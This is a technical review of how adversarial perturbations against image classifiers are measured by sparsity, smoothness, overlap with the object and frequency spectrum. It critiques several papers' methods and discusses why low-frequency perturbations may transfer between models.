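The Gini index and the Hoyer measure are both 0 when all changes are equal in size, as in patterns A and B. For pattern C, only the last term of the Gini sum is non-zero, so the Gini index is 1 − 2 × (1/2)/16 = 15/16. The Hoyer measure for pattern C is 1.

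The Gini index and the Hoyer measure can disagree about which of two perturbations is sparser. Suppose that, in a sixteen-pixel image, the first perturbation changes one pixel by 10 levels and the other fifteen by 1, and the second changes eight pixels by 1 and leaves the rest alone. The second is sparser by the Gini index (0.50 against 0.34), but the first is sparser by the Hoyer measure (0.56 against 0.39). Squaring makes the Hoyer measure depend mostly on the largest changes, whereas the Gini index gives more weight to how many pixels have little or no change.

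Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, use two measures that are easier to picture. The top-mass share is the fraction of the ℓ1 norm in the largest 1% or 5% of entries. The effective support is

$$S=\frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2},$$

which equals k when k entries change by the same amount and the rest do not change. It is 16 for patterns A and B and 1 for pattern C. The Hoyer measure contains the same information, since ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂ is the square root of S.

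Shirian and colleagues used these measures to test whether attacks with an ℓ1 budget need large changes at a few entries. They capped the change at any single entry, ran the attack within that cap, and then reran the uncapped attack at the ℓ1 norm the capped attack had used. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 raised the median effective support from 215 to 1,770 entries. On CIFAR-10's small images, a cap of 16/255 raised it from 37 to 90.

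Part of that increase follows from arithmetic, because if no entry exceeds c in magnitude, the effective support is at least ‖δ‖₁/c. An attack that uses the whole ImageNet budget of 20 (with pixel values between 0 and 1) under a cap of 4/255 must have an effective support of at least 1,275. In all 18 combinations of attack, standard model and dataset, some cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the uncapped success rate, which the arithmetic does not guarantee.

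This happened only when the attack searched within the cap. On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack succeeded 92% of the time when it searched under the cap from the start, but 47% of the time when its finished perturbation was cut down to the cap. Against an adversarially trained transformer, however, every cap that Shirian and colleagues tried reduced APGD's success rate by more than 5%.

### Smoothness

Patterns A and B have identical sparsity scores, although one is the finest possible grain and the other is two flat halves. Total variation separates them. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

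$$\text{TV}(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}|\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}|+\sum_{i,j}|\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}|.$$

A 4×4 image has 24 pairs of neighbours. In the checkerboard every pair differs by 2ε, so the total is 48ε. In pattern B only the four pairs across the middle differ, for a total of 8ε. If pattern C changes its one pixel by ε, that pixel differs from each of its four neighbours by ε, and the total is 4ε.

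By this measure the isolated spike, C, is the smoothest of the three, but only because its total magnitude is so small. Dividing each score by the perturbation's ℓ1 norm, which is 16ε for A and B and ε for C, gives 3 for A, 0.5 for B and 4 for C, which makes the spike the roughest.

Even normalised total variation cannot distinguish dense grain from scattered specks on a large image, but a sparsity measure can. The checkerboard scores 3 only because so many pixels in a 4×4 image are on the edge and lack some neighbours. On a large image its score approaches 4, the same as that of an isolated pixel.

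Correlation between neighbouring pixels is an older way to measure smoothness. In *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations for the CIFAR-10 test images on a CNN with standard training. They then multiplied the changes at pairs of pixels and averaged the products at each distance to get the covariance. They defined the decay length as the distance at which the covariance falls to 1/e (37%) of its starting value. For PGD, FGSM and a third attack, DeepFool, the correlations fell with distance much faster than those in the photographs. PGD and FGSM had almost identical covariances.

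Roth and colleagues concluded that standard classifiers rely too much on short-range patterns. They built a training penalty from the measured covariance to counter this.

Roth and colleagues' measurement is closely related to the power spectrum. For an image that wraps around at its edges, the covariances at all displacements are the Fourier transform of the power spectrum, so the two contain the same information. Roth and colleagues sorted displacements by distance alone, which discards direction. A short decay length indicates a broad spectrum, not necessarily a high-frequency one. For example, white noise has no correlation between neighbouring pixels, whereas the correlation in a checkerboard alternates between −1 and +1 and never decays.

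For the three small patterns, we can divide the average product over the 24 neighbouring pairs by the mean squared change. The results, with the other scores, are:

| | A: checkerboard | B: two halves | C: one interior pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 6.25% |
| Largest-region ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elongation | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Gini index | 0 | 0 | 15/16 |
| Hoyer measure | 0 | 0 | 1 |
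| Total variation | 48ε | 8ε | 4ε |
| Total variation ÷ ℓ1 norm | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Neighbour correlation | −1 | +0.67 | 0 |

Duhme and colleagues found no established smoothness measure for adversarial perturbations, so they proposed three. Two of them rest on the idea that smoothing changes a smooth pattern less than a rough one. If C_α(δ) is the perturbation after smoothing with strength α, the score is

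$$T(\delta)=-\int_0^\infty e^{-\alpha}\,|C_\alpha(\delta)-\delta|\,d\alpha .$$

Because of the minus sign, a higher score means a smoother perturbation, and the factor e^(−α) gives most of the weight to light smoothing. One version smooths with a Gaussian blur whose standard deviation is α pixels. The other uses a low-pass filter, which removes all frequencies above a cutoff, and lowers the cutoff as α rises. In practice, Duhme and colleagues use ten values of α, from 1 to 10.

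Their third measure predicts each pixel from its neighbours. Each prediction is a first-order Taylor approximation, which extends a neighbour's value in a straight line along the slope at that neighbour. Averaging these predictions over the neighbours gives δ_approx, and the score is −‖δ_approx − δ‖₂. A steady ramp is predicted exactly away from the image's border, so those pixels don't lower the score.

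All three versions mostly measure fine grain. With weights of e^(−α), the lightest of the ten smoothings gets 63% of the total weight and the next gets 23%. The lightest Gaussian blur keeps about 95% of the amplitude of a wave 20 pixels long, but less than 1% of the amplitude of stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel. The low-pass version starts with a cutoff at the Nyquist frequency (half the image size), which removes almost nothing, and then lowers the cutoff to 81% and 64% of that frequency.

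The Taylor measure can fail to distinguish stripes two pixels wide from a flat pattern. If one estimates the slope at a pixel from the two pixels on either side of it, which is a common method, the stripes are exactly predictable and get the same perfect score.

The Taylor score also does not measure where a perturbation is in the image. It is the ℓ2 norm of the filtered perturbation, so by Parseval's theorem it depends only on the perturbation's power spectrum, apart from border effects.

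### What changes with the norm

Duhme and colleagues built these measures to learn how the choice of norm affects a perturbation. The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of |δ|^p, and p need not be a whole number. They varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05.

In a simple model where the loss is linear with gradient w, the perturbation of a given ℓp norm that raises the loss most changes each pixel in proportion to |w|^(1/(p−1)). The changes are proportional to the gradient at p = 2, to its square at p = 1.5, and to its tenth power at p = 1.1, where nearly all the change goes to the few pixels with the steepest gradients. On this reasoning, sparsity should keep rising as p falls to 1.

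The experiment covered nine architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version: three ResNets, two VGGs (an older family of CNNs), two ViTs and two Swin transformers. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a collection of flower photographs and a collection of German traffic signs. For every model, dataset and p, Duhme and colleagues chose the budget at which accuracy fell to a third of its original value, so the perturbations had the same relative effect on accuracy but could differ in size.

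Averaged over models and datasets, smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3, contrary to the simple model, and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. Duhme and colleagues recommend p between 1.3 and 1.5 as the best compromise. The best values for CNNs clustered around 1.3, while those for transformers were usually higher and more scattered.

The smoothness result has a problem with size. The formulas apply to δ as it is, without dividing by a norm, so doubling a perturbation doubles its roughness score. Duhme and colleagues do rescale the finished curves to run from 0 to 1 for each measure, model and dataset, but this does not help when the size of δ changes along the curve. In the linear model it does change. Take two pixels with gradients 2 and 1, and suppose the attack must raise the loss by 10:

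| p | Change at the two pixels | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 0 | 5.00 |
| 1.2 | 4.92 and 0.15 | 4.93 |
| 1.5 | 4.44 and 1.11 | 4.58 |
| 2 | 4 and 2 | 4.47 |

The ℓ2 norm is smallest at p = 2 by definition, and about four-fifths of its fall comes before p = 1.5. An unnormalised smoothness score could therefore rise and level off even if the patterns became no smoother. Real networks are not linear, and some of the measured change may well reflect smoother patterns. Dividing every δ by its ℓ2 norm before scoring it would separate the effect of size from any change in smoothness. The sparsity curves do not have this problem because the Gini index and the Hoyer measure do not depend on size.

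The recommended range has another weakness. Duhme and colleagues pick the p that maximizes the lowest of the five rescaled scores. After rescaling, a measure that barely changes with p counts as much as one that changes a lot.

The attack algorithm also affected the results. At p = 1 the team used ℓ1-APGD, a version of PGD for the ℓ1 norm. For every larger p they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW), which repeatedly moves δ towards the best point within the budget. They added p = 1.01 to compare the two algorithms under nearly the same norm, and both sparsity and smoothness jumped between p = 1 and p = 1.01. For most models, AFW's perturbations were sparser, with fewer non-zero pixels, although the team states the opposite in one sentence of the paper.

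Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak in sparsity mainly to the change of algorithm. That change can explain the jump at the end of the curve, but not the decline just below 1.3, where AFW produced every perturbation. The decline may occur because a pixel can't go below black or above white, so an attack that needs a large change must move on to other pixels once the best ones reach their limits. That would fit the results for adversarially trained models, where attacks with p near 1 had to change almost the whole image.

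Shirian and colleagues found another sign that layout reflects the search as well as the model. Against a ViT on ImageNet, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped search could have reached any perturbation that the cap permits, so it missed many that work.

Duhme and colleagues tested each perturbation only on the model they had computed it for (a white-box test). Their results therefore describe how the norm affects structure, but not whether sparser or smoother perturbations transfer better.

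### Overlap with the object

Unlike the measures above, overlap measures use the content of the image. They compare the changed area with the object in the picture or with a saliency map, which marks the regions that contribute most to the model's answer.

*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya, 2021) uses GradCAM++ to produce saliency maps and keeps the regions scoring above 0.75 out of 1. It identifies changed pixels with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images by brightness, contrast and pattern. Precision is the share of the changed area that lies inside the salient region, and recall is the share of the salient region that changed.

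Pochimireddy and colleagues warn that changing every pixel gives a perturbation perfect recall, regardless of the image's content. Precision also needs a baseline, because changes scattered at random will have a precision of about 16% if the salient region fills 16% of the image.

They attacked MobileNetV2, a small CNN, on ImageNet, and set each attack's strength so that it fooled the network almost every time. FPGAP is their own attack, which limits the loss of SSIM instead of a norm, and FGM is the ℓ2 counterpart of FGSM. At one threshold they report:

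| Attack | Precision | Pixels changed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16% | 98% | 98% |
| FGM | 20% | 67% | 78% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 13% | 32% | 25% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 17% | 30% | 26% |
| FPGAP | 36% | 4.5% | 8% |

FGSM changed almost every pixel, so its precision of 16% is close to the average share of the image that is salient. Compared with that baseline, ordinary PGD does not concentrate its changes in salient regions, while FPGAP's precision is about twice what random placement would give. Pochimireddy and colleagues conclude that attacks that limit SSIM loss concentrate on the regions that matter for classification.

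The use of SSIM to detect changes may explain some of this. SSIM falls much further when noise lands on a plain background than on texture. With the usual constants, noise of 8 levels lowers it by about 0.52 in a flat patch, but by only 0.02 in a patch whose brightness varies by 40 levels. The table uses a threshold of 0.11, so the same noise counts as a change in a clear sky but not in an animal's fur. Noise spread evenly over a photograph would therefore seem to avoid a textured object. FPGAP also has an advantage on this test, because it limits the same quantity that the test uses to detect changes.

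Another method compares the perturbation with the object's outline, so it doesn't need a saliency map. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) divides each perturbation into components, which are groups of pixels whose effects on the model depend strongly on one another. A component counts as foreground if more of its pixels lie on the object than on the background. Perturbations of adversarially trained networks had more foreground components than those of standard networks. The majority rule is coarse because it treats a component with 51% of its pixels on the object the same as one that lies entirely inside it.

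## Which frequencies do perturbations use, and why?

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) reject the common belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. Many perturbations do look like fine grain, and early defences that blurred images or compressed them as JPEGs had some success, presumably because they removed fine detail. But Maiya and colleagues point out that most of the experiments behind the belief used CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and that the same defences are of doubtful value on ImageNet.

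Part of the disagreement is over the term "high-frequency", which can mean that most of a perturbation's energy lies above some cutoff, or only that a larger share does than in an ordinary photograph. Yin and colleagues use the term in the relative sense, because natural images have so little energy at high frequencies. White noise is high-frequency by that standard, although its spectrum is flat. Their statement that the perturbations of standard models are "more high-frequency in nature" would therefore be true even if those perturbations had flat spectra. They add that adversarial training concentrates the perturbations at low frequencies.

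### Fourier heat maps

The single-frequency test of Yin and colleagues produces a Fourier heat map. To make one for CIFAR-10, they take each frequency (u, v) in turn and build a wave with an ℓ2 norm of 4 and energy only at (u, v) and its mirror image. They add the wave to 1,000 test images, flipping its sign at random and treating each colour channel separately. The model's error rate on those images sets the colour of one cell in a 32×32 grid, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. Because mirror-image cells represent the same wave, the 1,024 cells hold only 514 separate measurements.

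The ImageNet experiment used a norm of 15.7 and the whole validation set. The standard model was again highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, but the published map shows only the central 63×63 cells. On a 224-pixel image, these are waves with at most 31 cycles along either axis, out of a possible 112, and they make up about 8% of all coefficients. Even the waves near the edge of the map are fairly slow, so the result supports the usual claim about adversarial noise less than it seems to.

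The waves used to make a heat map also differ from an attack in two ways. First, they are large. If each colour channel receives the full norm, as the formula implies, their RMSE is about 32 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, four times the common attack limit of 8. Second, the position of their crests does not depend on the image. To a first approximation, a wave with a random sign is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, whereas a gradient attack sets the sign and position of every wave to raise it. Heat maps therefore show which frequencies a model is sensitive to, but they do not directly show which frequencies an attack will use.

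### The same attack on different datasets

Maiya and colleagues measured gradients instead. They ran PGD on a ResNet-18, computed the gradient of the model's highest class score with respect to the perturbation, applied the DCT, and averaged over the validation images. A large coefficient means that a small change at that frequency would alter the score a lot. With standard training, the large coefficients were at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version with 64-pixel images. The team concluded that the spectrum of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset, and that they are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon.

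Image size is a rival explanation. A pattern that repeats ten times across an image is at 63% of the Nyquist frequency in a 32-pixel image but only 9% in a 224-pixel one, so the same pattern can count as high-frequency in one dataset and low-frequency in another. To test this, Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet images and trained new models on them. They report similar behaviour at the smaller sizes, and also with a VGG-16 and with ℓ2 attacks.

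"Low to middle" is a loose description, though. The published pictures use histogram equalisation, which spreads the shades evenly over the image, so they show the ranking of the coefficients but not how much larger one is than another. For their other experiments, the team numbered the 64 frequencies of an 8×8 DCT block from 0 to 63 in zigzag order and called everything up to 32 low. In the standard order, stripes with 98 cycles across a 224-pixel image are number 28 and count as low, but the same stripes turned by 90 degrees are number 35 and count as high.

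The difference between datasets seems to come from which frequencies the models learn from. Maiya and colleagues trained models on images with some frequencies randomly deleted. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Even very high deletion rates in the top quarter had little or no effect, except on CIFAR-10. ImageNet models evidently depend much more on broad structure than CIFAR-10 models, which can classify images from fine detail alone.

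ImageNet's fine detail does contain usable information. Yin and colleagues trained a model on photographs high-pass filtered so heavily that people could see almost nothing in them, and the model still reached more than 50% accuracy. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model can classify by fine detail if it has to, but loses little accuracy without it when broad structure is available.

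*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* compares CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have images of the same size and kind but 10 and 100 classes. The team generated PGD perturbations, filtered them, and tested them on the model used to generate them. The high-frequency part did more damage than the low-frequency part on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100. The images alone can hardly explain this reversal, so the classes that a model must tell apart seem to matter too.

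### The same images with different training

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* also shows that perturbations of the same images depend on how the model was trained. For each dataset, the team trained three ResNet-18 networks: a standard one, an adversarially trained one, and one trained only on low-pass filtered images. They then computed 20-step PGD perturbations on each network, with a budget of 8/255, and averaged the spectra.

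The perturbations of the adversarially trained networks tended towards low frequencies on every dataset. Those of the networks trained on filtered images were also more concentrated at low frequencies than those of the standard networks. The filter had kept a square block of low frequencies, and the outline of a square appeared in the average spectrum of the perturbations on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The square came from the networks, which had learned to use the frequencies inside it; the perturbations themselves were not filtered.

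The accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 show how much each network relies on low frequencies. The columns give accuracy when the test images keep all 32×32 coefficients, only the central 16×16 or only the central 8×8, and then accuracy on unfiltered images under the PGD attack:

| Training | All frequencies | 16×16 | 8×8 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 46.7% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
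| On low-pass images | 92.0% | 91.5% | 45.3% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 82.0% | 78.6% | 57.8% | 51.7% |

Removing three-quarters of the coefficients lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about three points, while the standard network loses almost half its accuracy. But relying on low frequencies does not by itself make a network robust. The network trained on low-pass images also relies on low frequencies, and PGD defeats it almost every time by putting the perturbation's energy into the frequencies it uses.

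How far adversarial training shifts the spectrum depends on where the spectrum started. Maiya and colleagues measured models' gradients and found that adversarial training moved the sensitivity of CIFAR-10 models from high to low frequencies. ImageNet models were already sensitive to lower frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated that sensitivity further. Maiya and colleagues therefore reject the general claim that adversarial training shifts a model's sensitivity from high to low frequencies.

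### From the gradient to the perturbation

All these results have a common cause in the way gradient attacks work. Let g be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by approximately the sum of the products of g and δ, and Parseval's theorem has a version for products:

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)\;\approx\;\sum_{m,n}g_{m,n}\,\delta_{m,n}\;=\;\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v}\overline{\hat g_{u,v}}\;\hat\delta_{u,v}.$$

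The bar reverses the angle of a complex number. Each frequency contributes one term to the sum. The term is large if the gradient has a large coefficient at that frequency and the perturbation's wave is in step with the gradient's, and it is zero if the gradient's coefficient is zero.

Among perturbations with ℓ2 norm at most ε, δ = εg/‖g‖₂ raises this sum the most. It is a rescaled copy of the gradient g, so it has the same share of its energy at each frequency as the gradient does. For example, if 30% of the gradient's energy lies above some cutoff frequency, 30% of the perturbation's energy does too.

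*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proves the "basis trick", which connects the pixel gradient with the model's sensitivity to each frequency. The proof treats the model as if it received the image's Fourier coefficients and first converted them to pixels. By the chain rule, multiplying the pixel gradient by the adjoint of this conversion (the transpose, for a real matrix) gives the loss's sensitivity to each coefficient. If the conversion preserves lengths and angles, its adjoint is also its inverse, which is the Fourier transform. The Fourier transform of the pixel gradient therefore gives the sensitivity to every frequency at once. The same is true of the DCT with the scale factors given earlier.

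Krishnamachari and colleagues define a model's Fourier sensitivity as the share of the gradient's power in each ring of frequencies, excluding the zero-frequency component (the mean) and averaged over images. Measured on 1,000 validation images per dataset, sensitivity depended on the dataset, architecture and training method, but was fairly consistent from image to image. Standard ImageNet models were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies. The team adds up the power in each ring instead of averaging it, and combines the three colour channels before the transform. Both choices, described earlier, affect the measured sensitivity.

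They also changed the sensitivity deliberately by adding a training penalty on the gradient's power outside a chosen band. This produced networks sensitive mainly to low, middle or high frequencies. The architecture and the images alone therefore do not determine which frequencies a network is sensitive to.

### Where the match is inexact

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best single step is the one that FGSM takes, δ = ε·sign(g). Taking the sign changes the spectrum. Maiya and colleagues note that it leaks some low-frequency content into high frequencies, so the ℓ∞ perturbations they tried to confine to certain frequencies were not strictly confined. Two rows of pixels show that the effect can go either way:

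| Gradient | Its energy | Energy after taking the sign |
|---|---|---|
| One slow wave on eight pixels | 100% at 1 cycle | 85% at 1 cycle, 15% at 3 cycles |
| (3, 1, −1, −3) | 80% at 1 cycle, 20% at 2 cycles | 100% at 1 cycle |

On the eight-pixel row, the sign step turns a smooth wave into a square one, whose sharp edges add a higher-frequency wave. On the four-pixel row, the faster wave is too weak to change any sign, so it disappears. If a gradient behaves like correlated Gaussian noise, then in theory about 64% of the sign pattern's energy has the gradient's spectrum, and the other 36% has a more spread-out version of it. Real gradients are not exactly Gaussian, but an ℓ∞ perturbation will usually have a flatter spectrum than the gradient that produced it.

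Repeated steps also affect which frequencies a perturbation uses, because PGD computes a new gradient after each step and adds the steps together. Over ten equal steps, a wave that keeps the same sign grows tenfold in amplitude, while one whose sign changes at random grows only about threefold and ends up with a tenth as much energy. Repetition therefore favours frequencies at which the gradient stays the same as the image changes, until pixels reach the limits of the budget. The effect was apparently small on CIFAR-10, since Roth and colleagues found almost identical covariances for PGD and one-step FGSM.

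The argument of Maiya and colleagues also has a gap. They state that the DCT of their gradient is proportional to the DCT of the perturbation, which would hold for one ℓ2 step up or down the same function. But they differentiated the highest class score, whereas their attacks increase the loss, which also depends on the other classes' scores. Their pictures are therefore good evidence about sensitivity but somewhat indirect evidence about δ. The average spectra in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* are computed from the perturbations themselves, and they also show that adversarial training leads to low frequencies.

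### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single δ that makes a model err on many different images. Krishnamachari and colleagues mention the view that such perturbations exist because networks are sensitive to particular Fourier directions. The single waves that Tsuzuku and Sato added to every photograph are a simple example. Yin and colleagues also found Fourier patterns that raised ImageNet error rates above 90% while leaving the images recognisable to people.

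The same approximation suggests how the spectrum of a universal perturbation could differ from that of an ordinary one. To raise the total loss over many images, a single δ has to follow the sum of their gradients. Suppose every image's gradient has a strong wave at the same high frequency, but the crests fall in different places from image to image. The average of the individual spectra will peak at that frequency, but the waves will largely cancel in the sum of the gradients, so including them in δ would do little to raise the total loss. Waves that raise the loss in the same position on most images are more useful in a universal perturbation. Averaging the spectra of thousands of separate perturbations cannot show which frequencies those waves have.

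### Standard and adversarially trained models

If a perturbation's spectrum follows the surrogate's sensitivity, two models that are sensitive to different frequencies should be poor surrogates for each other. Zheng and colleagues attribute weak transfer between standard and adversarially trained models to this difference in sensitivity. They tested every combination of surrogate and target among standard and adversarially trained versions of three ImageNet architectures, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. They also drew a frequency saliency map for each model, which shows the magnitude of the Fourier transform of the model's input gradient. Krishnamachari and colleagues turn the same quantity into curves.

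The three standard models had similar maps, even though Swin-B is a transformer and the others are CNNs. Their sensitivity was nearly even across the spectrum, except that all three were less sensitive to certain frequencies, including the very lowest. The adversarially trained models were also sensitive across the whole spectrum, but most sensitive to those same frequencies. Transfer followed the same split between standard and adversarially trained models. With one of the attacks, the best surrogate for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, not the standard ResNet-50. For the standard ConvNeXt-B, it was the standard Swin-B, not the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B.

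An even frequency map for standard ImageNet models seems to contradict Maiya and colleagues, who point to low-to-middle frequencies. The two results are hard to compare directly because they come from different networks and are displayed differently. Both are evidence against the idea that standard ImageNet models are sensitive mainly to the highest frequencies.

Similar maps cannot fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric and transfer is not. Perturbations from all the surrogates, including the adversarially trained ones, transferred well to the standard ResNet-50. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the other models cover a broader range of frequencies than ResNet-50 does. A simpler possibility is that the standard ResNet-50 is easy to fool. The heat maps in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* show that adversarially trained networks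 are less sensitive than standard ones at most frequencies, so perturbations of any kind would have less effect on them. That would explain the asymmetry, but not why the standard ResNet-50 was a poor surrogate for its own adversarially trained version. A surrogate with a different architecture did better against the same target, so the surrogate's training must matter as well.

The maps also leave out phase. Two models could have identical maps even if every wave in one gradient were a quarter of a cycle out of step with the same wave in the other. To a first approximation, a perturbation that follows one gradient would then have no effect on the other model. In this approximation, shared frequencies are necessary but not sufficient for transfer.

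An average spectrum can leave out properties of a perturbation that affect what a model learns from it. Yin and colleagues trained a model on images with random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of artificial fog. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for a model trained without the noise.

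### How closely do sensitivities agree?

Work on another kind of attack, the hard-label attack, gives a finer comparison between a CNN and a vision transformer. The attacker sees only the target's top answer and searches for a perturbation by querying the target repeatedly. To find a good starting point for this search, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, measured which frequencies models are sensitive to. They divided 1,000 ImageNet photographs into 8×8 blocks, added noise to one of the 64 DCT coefficients in every block, and recorded the loss. They did this separately for brightness and for two colour channels.

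The published sensitivity curves cover a ResNet-50, a ViT-B-32 (a transformer with 32-pixel patches) and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. In all three, sensitivity declined unevenly from low to high frequencies. The attack also worked on CLIP models, which learn from pairs of images and captions, but these curves do not include one.

Liu and colleagues then compared the curves with how much each coefficient varies across the blocks of clean photographs. A model might plausibly be most sensitive to the frequencies in which its training images vary most. These are the correlations:

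| | ViT-B-32 | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Blue-difference colour | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
| Red-difference colour | 0.88 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

The paper's text describes a strong and significant correlation for both the ViT and the ResNet-50. For the ResNet-50, this is true only of the colour channels. Its correlation for brightness is indistinguishable from zero, so the variation in clean images is a poor guide to the ResNet-50's curve for brightness, the channel to which all the models were most sensitive.

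Noise shaped by the image's own frequency variation still gave a better starting point than the alternatives. On the ResNet-50, it reached the decision boundary at an average ℓ2 norm of 28.9, compared with 49.4 for Gaussian noise, which has a flat spectrum. Two earlier attacks, which begin by changing every pixel in the same direction, reached the boundary at norms of 115 and 148. A uniform change has the lowest possible frequency, so going lower does not always help. This agrees with the maps of Zheng and colleagues, in which the very lowest frequencies are neglected.

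In an ablation, Liu and colleagues replaced this general starting point with one built from the single DCT channel to which the ResNet-50 was most sensitive. The success rate against the ResNet-50 rose by 8.5 points with a limit of 50 queries and by 5 points with a limit of 500, but the success rate against a vision transformer fell by 21 points (the paper does not give the query limit). A less extreme version, which used a model's whole sensitivity curve instead of only its peak, reduced success on the transformer by 8 and 5 points.

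The changes are all multiples of half a point, which would fit a test set of 200 images. If the test set is that size, a gain of 5 points is ten images and could be partly luck, but a loss of 21 points is too large to be explained by luck. The two networks have roughly similar curves, but the ResNet-50's most sensitive channel was a bad choice for the transformer.

This is evidence about shared sensitivity and only indirectly about transfer. The search kept querying the target after the starting point, so it had many chances to correct a poor start. A transferred perturbation gets no such corrections, so a mismatch in the most sensitive frequencies might weaken it more. But a perturbation from a gradient attack rarely puts all its energy into one channel, which makes it less dependent on any single peak.

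## Do low-frequency perturbations transfer better?

If models agree more about broad structure than about fine grain, an attacker should do better by leaving the grain out. Some papers report large gains from doing this, while others find a gain only against certain targets, or none. The results are hard to compare, partly because "low-frequency attack" can mean three different procedures:

- *Filtering afterwards*: the attacker computes δ on the surrogate as usual, then deletes its high frequencies.
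- *Restricting the search*: the attacker allows only low frequencies in δ at every step of the computation.
- *Blurring the input*: at every step, the attacker shows the surrogate a blurred copy of the whole perturbed image, but does not filter δ itself.

### What a restriction costs, and when it pays

Let P stand for deleting everything outside the low-frequency band, and let g be the gradient of the surrogate's loss. A restricted search tries to raise L(x + Pz), whose gradient with respect to z is Pg. For a single step with an ℓ2 budget ε, the two ways of removing high frequencies from δ give

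$$\delta_{\text{filtered}}=\varepsilon\,\frac{Pg}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \delta_{\text{restricted}}=\varepsilon\,\frac{Pg}{\|Pg\|_2}.$$

In a single-step attack, restricting the perturbation to a low-frequency band and filtering it afterward produce the same pattern at different sizes. Suppose the band holds 25% of the gradient's energy. The restricted perturbation has the full allowed norm and raises the surrogate's loss half as much as an unrestricted one would. The filtered perturbation has half that norm and raises the loss a quarter as much as the unrestricted one. A perturbation that stops working after filtering may therefore have failed only because it became too small. When an attack takes many steps, the patterns differ as well, because the restricted search computes each new gradient at an image that contains only low-frequency changes.

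Blurring the input weakens the high frequencies in each gradient. But it also removes detail from the photograph before it reaches the surrogate, and under an ℓ∞ budget the sign step can put some high frequencies back into δ.

Restricting the search always costs something on the surrogate, at least for a single small step. It can still help on the target. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has norm 3 at low frequencies and 4 at high frequencies, so its total norm is 5. Let t_L and t_H be the same two norms for the target's gradient, and let c_L and c_H be the cosines between the two models' gradients within each band. Per unit of ε, the target's loss rises by

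$$\frac{3\,c_L t_L+4\,c_H t_H}{5}\ \text{ without a restriction},\qquad c_L t_L\ \text{ with low frequencies only}.$$

With c_L = 0.5, three targets give different answers:

| Target | t_L | t_H | c_H | Unrestricted | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees fairly well on fine grain | 3 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.86 | 1.50 |
| Agrees poorly on fine grain | 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| Hardly responds to fine grain | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.50 |

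Restricting the perturbation to low frequencies lowers the rise on the surrogate from 5 to 3 in every case. Whether the restriction helps on the target depends on how strongly the target responds to high-frequency components and how similarly the two models respond to them.

### Low frequencies, or just fewer frequencies?

A restricted search has fewer directions to try, which might by itself stop δ from fitting the surrogate too closely. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested this explanation in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, using the momentum iterative method (MIM), which repeats the sign step and carries over gradients from earlier steps. Throughout the attack, they masked the DCT of δ to keep the lowest frequencies, a middle band, the highest frequencies or a random selection, with the same number of coefficients in each case.

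Their images were 299 pixels wide. A typical mask kept 128×128 coefficients, or 18% of the total. The low-frequency version of this mask kept frequencies up to about 64 cycles per image along each axis, a little over 40% of the Nyquist frequency, so it still allowed some fairly fine patterns.

The low mask always did better than the other three. All four searches were equally small, so search size can't explain the difference. Sharma and colleagues saw the same trends when they smoothed δ with a Gaussian filter or shrank it and enlarged it again. But the masks may not have kept equal shares of the gradient's energy, and the low mask may have done better because it kept the frequencies where the gradient was strongest.

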